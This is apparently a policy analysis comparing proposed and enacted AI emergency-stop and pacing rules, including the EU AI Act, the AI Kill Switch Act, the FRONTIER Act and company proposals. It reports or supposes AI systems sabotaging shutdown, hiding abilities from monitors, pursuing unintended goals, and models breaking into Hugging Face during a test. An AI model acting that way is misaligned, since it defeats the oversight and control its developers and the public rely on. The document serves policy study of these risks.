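The EU AI Act gives a regulator the power that the American states lack. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The lower threshold matters because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

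The EU's code of practice explains in more detail how companies can meet the law's requirements. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies. Signatories promise to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine this year could reach about $138 million, equal to 18 hours of its recent sales. Next year's limit will be over $1 billion because the company has grown quickly.

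| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| Duty to test | Follow own framework | Follow own framework | Yes, with details in the code |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |
| Power to halt a model | None | None on safety grounds | Restrict, withdraw or recall in the EU |
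| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The Commission's power suits a deliberate withdrawal better than an emergency stop, because officials would normally evaluate the model and talk to the developer first. A recall would also apply only to the European market, so a company could keep using the model internally in California and selling it to Americans.

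### Federal arrangements and the fight over state laws

Federal testing depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and the government made further testing agreements with developers in May 2026. The executive order of 2 June invited companies to share models before release. In August, the administration drew up a framework for voluntary reviews but didn't publish it, so the public can't tell what happens if a model fails one. The White House Accord of September is voluntary too.

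President Trump has tried to override the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so SB 53 still applies. Congress could override state laws, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

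Technology companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rule, since complying with several slightly different ones costs money and may not make anyone safer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that a federal law might freeze the rules while the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of one proposal (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The dispute matters less for emergency stops, because none of the three state laws gives anyone the power to halt a dangerous model.

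### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July that would create such a power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

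Read literally, the revenue test would exempt the newest and most capable models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The drafters presumably meant revenue from a company's AI products in general. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

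Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These options matter if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, because an abrupt shutdown could do harm.

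The Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of incident count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
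- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

This trigger is too narrow because it requires something to have happened already, so a test showing that a model could help build a biological weapon wouldn't be enough. It is also too broad, since an office assistant that ignores an instruction and deletes some files might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, though, so the Secretary couldn't properly shut down a whole model over a few deleted files.

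The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it probably would not have covered either. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models reached someone else's servers. In the Fable case, researchers had found a way past the safeguards, but on the public evidence the model hadn't escaped anyone's control or caused serious damage.

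A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to check this, for instance by inspecting the site. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

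The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. A company could fix the fault and still depend on the Secretary's goodwill or a court to get the order lifted. Companies could also be slower to report problems because they wouldn't know how long a resulting shutdown might last.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the fine would cost it less than obeying an order that put more than 11% of that revenue at risk. But few companies would make that choice, because the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and openly defying a judge is much more dangerous than paying a fine.

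The bill's supporters include ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that companies that can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warns that the required controls might be hard to build. That concern is fair for finer controls, such as disabling a single ability, but much less so for cutting off users, which Anthropic did within hours in June.

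In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, also planned to introduce a kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A more careful design in the FRONTIER Act

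*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but before doing so in an urgent case. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify it. A final order would need a written finding of the facts and would last up to 90 days. Officials could therefore halt a model for about four and a half months before they had to make a fresh finding.

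Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met them or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. These rules protect a company far better than the Kill Switch Act does. The criteria also give engineers a specific target, which Anthropic lacked in June. However, the courts generally could not intervene until an order was final.

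The biggest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Today's embedded evaluators have no comparable duty to alert someone who can order a stop. But the organisation would be chosen and paid by the developer, so it might be slow to conclude that a model posed such a risk.

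The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which improves the odds of some federal law next year. They would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most Senate bills, and many more to override a veto. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

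### A ban, and lawsuits seeking a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The first part is hard to apply because current models already outperform most people at many mental tasks and do worse at others, so a regulator would have to decide which tasks count. The ban would also not remove the need for an emergency stop, because a company could cause a disaster with a model well short of superintelligence.

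Some opponents of AI development have turned to the courts instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings. Florida has also sued for a halt. A judge can issue an urgent order in days but would first want good evidence of imminent harm, and the companies hold most of that evidence. The suits may force them to disclose it, which could matter more than the halt the plaintiffs seek.

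### What an emergency stop needs

An emergency stop needs a trigger that people can recognise quickly, and the trigger should require more evidence for a longer stop. Suppose a stop covers all of Anthropic's models, costs $184 million a day in lost sales, and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. A one-day stop is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 1.8%. A 45-day stop costs $8.3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 83%. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the 45-day stop is worth it if the chance is above about 0.8%.

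Weak evidence can therefore justify a short stop even when it can't justify a long one. The FRONTIER Act requires more for a final order than for a provisional one, but 45 days is a long time for a provisional order to rest on a preliminary judgement. A better rule might allow a stop of two or three days on a credible warning and require more evidence for each extension. OpenAI's internal rule applies the same principle on a smaller scale by giving staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

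Both bills give the authority to act to a member of the president's cabinet, who must also be willing to use it. A secretary might never use it if they share Trump's view of the danger, or might use it too readily against a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and published orders offer some protection against misuse. Its referral rule makes inaction harder to excuse, but the bill doesn't force the Secretary to act.

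Companies need to practise the stop procedure so that it works in an emergency. A developer could move a small share of its customers to an older model for an hour and measure how long the switch took and what broke. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a drill. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop, but its standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary and could be issued three months after the deadline for the binding rules.

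Outsiders then have to verify that the model has stopped, both to protect the public and to reassure rivals. There must also be a rule for restarting, because without one officials may keep a model offline only because nobody wants to be blamed for releasing it.

### Which systems anyone could stop

A hosted model, such as Fable, is the easiest to stop and to check. If other cloud companies also sell access to it, the procedure has to include them. In the United States, the law is the weak point, because officials would have to either use the contested export rules again or persuade the company to cooperate.

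Developers can also stop a training run and later resume it from a snapshot, but no American law clearly lets the government order them to stop. The Kill Switch Act would do little to change that, because the abilities it requires concern running a model and giving people access to it. The FRONTIER Act would cover training explicitly. Checking compliance would still be difficult, because inspectors would have to confirm that the computers weren't training something else.

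Stopping internal use of a model is technically as easy as stopping public access, and it costs the company no direct sales. Governments would have much more trouble stopping internal use because officials may not know that a dangerous model exists. California's quarterly summaries help a little, but the developer writes them, and three months is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks. The Kill Switch Act would exclude models used only internally, which is a serious gap because most of the 2026 incidents that led companies to pause training happened during internal work or tests.

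An order to stop an open-weight model has to come before release to be fully effective. After release, a government could order the developer to shut down its hosted version and stop distributing the weights, but it couldn't recall copies that others had already downloaded. Even the FRONTIER Act binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Regulators would therefore need to see the test results before the developer published the weights. SB 53 lets a developer publish its results on the same day as the model, which is too late for anyone to use them to prevent the release.

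## Statements and surveys: whether companies would slow down together

No American law yet makes the leading developers slow down together, although several of their leaders say they want one. They argue that a company can't slow down much alone but could if its rivals had to as well. In the pacing model, this is true when the danger is great enough and the firms can see each other's progress. It is harder to tell whether real companies would accept such a law, because most of their statements leave out who would order a stop and when.

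### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published an essay by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. They called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments together slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

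Employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

The letter is a request for preparation and doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the request by describing the signatories as urging the government to slow AI development. Someone who wants to halt training next month could sign the letter, and so could someone who thinks the tools for a slowdown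 should stay unused for a decade.

The signatories included unusually senior staff. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Staff from Microsoft and Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when a user called akrolsmir (2026) saved it on the day it appeared, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

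OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter as companies. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs", and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement that tools to slow development are needed. Meta declined to comment, and Google hadn't replied when CNN published its story.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This may be the letter's most useful effect, because in the middle region of the pacing model, a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Each company now knows that senior people at the others take the idea seriously. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

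The letter is a poor substitute for a survey. People chose whether to sign, nobody knows how many read it and declined, and none of its requests would cost a signatory's employer money. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some feared consequences at work, though others may value their privacy. A useful survey would anonymously ask executives how long they would stop if a model failed a specified test, first if their rivals were bound by the same rule and then if they were not. The difference between the two answers would measure how much competition matters.

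### Amodei's September plan

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone in important ways, so researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

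Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

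Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. It also put building an automated AI researcher at the top of the company's goals. OpenAI wants to use that researcher to work on alignment, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but automated AI research is what the letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow down.

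### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

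The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them.

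None of the four layers defines when a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could satisfy it with a lenient auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios reporter Basu (2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let companies police themselves.

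The July letter asked the US government to support work that would make pacing possible. At the signing, the US president said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A government that sees AI this way has little reason to ask its companies to slow down, unless it becomes convinced they could lose control of their models.

### Amodei's proposed law

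Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out the five principles in detail:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
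- A government body, or a tester it licenses, would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or further training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait about 60–90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait.
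- The authorities could block training or deployment when a model reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

This is much closer to an emergency stop than anything in the accord, because it would let an outside body halt training. It would also cover internal use, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Amodei also takes two positions that could cost Anthropic money. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for careless harm even if they follow the law.

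Until such a law passes, Anthropic is bound only by its own 14-day waiting period, which it calls an experiment. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60–90 days would add 12–18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

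Even these totals are upper limits. Each wait will delay the work by less than its full length, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model to develop the next one. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### A limit on how capable models may become

Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

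Besides misuse and accidents, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned AI if its abilities far exceeded what they could understand, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They also say that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but they give no numbers for the limits and don't say who would enforce them.

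Their main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called loss, instead. If perplexity falls from 8 to 7, loss falls from 2.08 to 1.95.

Perplexity is a single number that improves fairly steadily, so a company can predict roughly when it will reach a limit. However, Pachocki, who proposed the measure, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies. If two models predict the same text equally well, but one processes whole words and the other half-words, the first might have a perplexity of 64 per word and the second 8 per half-word. A shared limit would therefore need a shared test text and a common unit. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come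 from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

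The last objection is serious because loss measures a model after pre-training, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach. A limit based on loss alone could therefore move more of the work into a stage that already worries the companies. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, but then the limit depends on which tests it chooses.

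A limit on computing power would have its own problems. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer training operations than the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If the law counts operations as Kaplan does, it may not cover some of the most capable models on sale.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would call a stop | What would trigger it | How outsiders would check | Binding if rivals refuse? |
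|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Not specified | Not specified | With tools that don't exist yet | No |
| Amodei's September plan | Not settled | Limits still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators | Only the evaluators, at Anthropic |
| White House Accord | Each company | None | An auditor the company hires | Controls and audits promised regardless, but no stop |
| Amodei's proposed law | A government agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | Official or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Yes, once it is law |
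| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | A new model that advances the frontier | METR's staff may be able to | Yes, but Anthropic can end the experiment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Left open | Reaching a limit without adequate safeguards | Perplexity and other tests | No specific limit promised |

Meeting Kaplan's objections would change the trigger in the last row, but not who enforces it. The table also shows that the companies have promised to do little alone. The 14-day wait is the only limit on speed that now applies to the company that proposed it, and it doesn't stop Anthropic from training or selling anything.

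### Whether binding rivals would be enough

Even Amodei doesn't fully claim that companies would stop if their rivals had to, which weakens the case that they would. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. A rule that bound everyone would remove only the first of these three reasons.

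Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable, and presumes Amodei would still oppose it. If that is right, rivalry explains why Anthropic won't slow down much alone, but it isn't the only reason the company won't stop. Representative Greg Casar, a critic who wants more than pacing, responded to the essay by promoting his bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

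Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their tone has changed markedly since 2023, when they and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop its creation would be risky and difficult. But the new statement applies only if building superintelligence would mean giving up control, and OpenAI doesn't say who would decide whether it would.

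The statements suggest only that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably accept a temporary slowdown, or a rule that ties progress to safeguards, if it also applied to their main competitors. There is much less reason to think they would welcome a long halt, even a universal one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international body to set standards for new models. CNN reports that Altman, Musk and Nadella endorsed the idea. A standards body could make it easier for companies to slow down together, but supporting one doesn't commit a company to delaying anything.

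Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Frequent releases don't prove carelessness, since each may be a small step, but rivals watching Google this autumn would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

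Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter in his own name, and Meta declined to comment on it. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Musk also signed the accord. He had earlier supported Amodei's call for pacing but doubted that research would slow. The accord is the most concrete joint promise so far from Google, Meta and xAI, but it does not commit them to stopping.

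No Chinese company signed the accord, and people in China may see the proposals differently. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public days before its June call for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls during negotiations. Chinese developers would then be agreeing to slow down while behind and short of chips, so their government would probably want something in return. The two countries have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

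### Three objections to coordination

Some critics think coordination would mainly protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't address how to align the officials who could halt it. Axios predicted similar accusations in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026).

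The objection applies to some of Amodei's principles more than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, although the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period, however, would mostly slow whoever was ahead, because it applies after a large jump in capability. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. The order against Fable 5 showed that a government can halt a model on little public evidence, and Amodei's answer is to require a clear procedure. The FRONTIER Act sets out such a procedure in more detail, with time limits and hearings.

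American antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. Rivals that agree to delay products or limit output may break it, even if their motive is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

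A statute would largely solve this, because companies that obey the same law aren't making a private deal. Pachocki's version of common limits may also be easier to defend, since each company would adopt them individually. Competition law doesn't prevent a company from delaying its own model because of a bad test result. It gives companies a good reason to ask for help with a joint slowdown, but it doesn't justify releasing a model they believe to be dangerous.

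The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's essay as quoted by WPXI. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If a waiting period added 60–90 days to every generation and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations.

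That calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. Some developers train their models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation, so they would have less to copy if the best models improved more slowly. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to manage the risk. Still, the objection is a strong argument against a long American pause without China, though a weak one against delaying a few weeks to fix a known fault.

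Developers of open-weight models can't enforce a waiting period, because anyone who downloads a model can use it to help build another the same day. Governments could apply the wait only to the large developers they can inspect. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, so its plan would have to work alongside them. These models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a slowdown at the frontier would have to be short or also cover their developers.

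### How much weight to give the statements

Even companies that don't intend to slow down have reasons to talk about it, since such talk can impress regulators, reassure the public and attract staff. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This can spread good practices, but it also rewards companies for appearing careful. Zvi suspects that some candidates cite safety mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

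Staff who joined a company because of a promise can make that promise harder to break, since they may leave if the company abandons it. But in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it has continued to grow, so this pressure has limits.

A statement is better evidence when the speaker gives something up by making it. A chief executive gives up almost nothing by signing a letter that asks the government for tools. Publishing training data that competitors could learn from is a bigger sacrifice, and Kaplan notes that companies rarely do it. Pachocki and Kaplan both published such data, which suggests a real interest in a shared measure, but not a willingness to stop when it reaches a certain value.

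Specific promises are also more informative, because people can tell when a company breaks them. A limit of 14 days is specific, whereas one that evolves with society's confidence could mean almost anything. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, so it could keep to the 14 days and still avoid most of the limit's effect. Someone outside the company's management has to be able to check those decisions.

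A much stronger promise would name the next model, the test it must pass and an outside evaluator who decides whether it has passed. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release its next flagship model until METR confirms that the company's monitors catch a set share of planted misbehaviour, even if Google releases a better model first. None of the proposals in the table includes such a promise.
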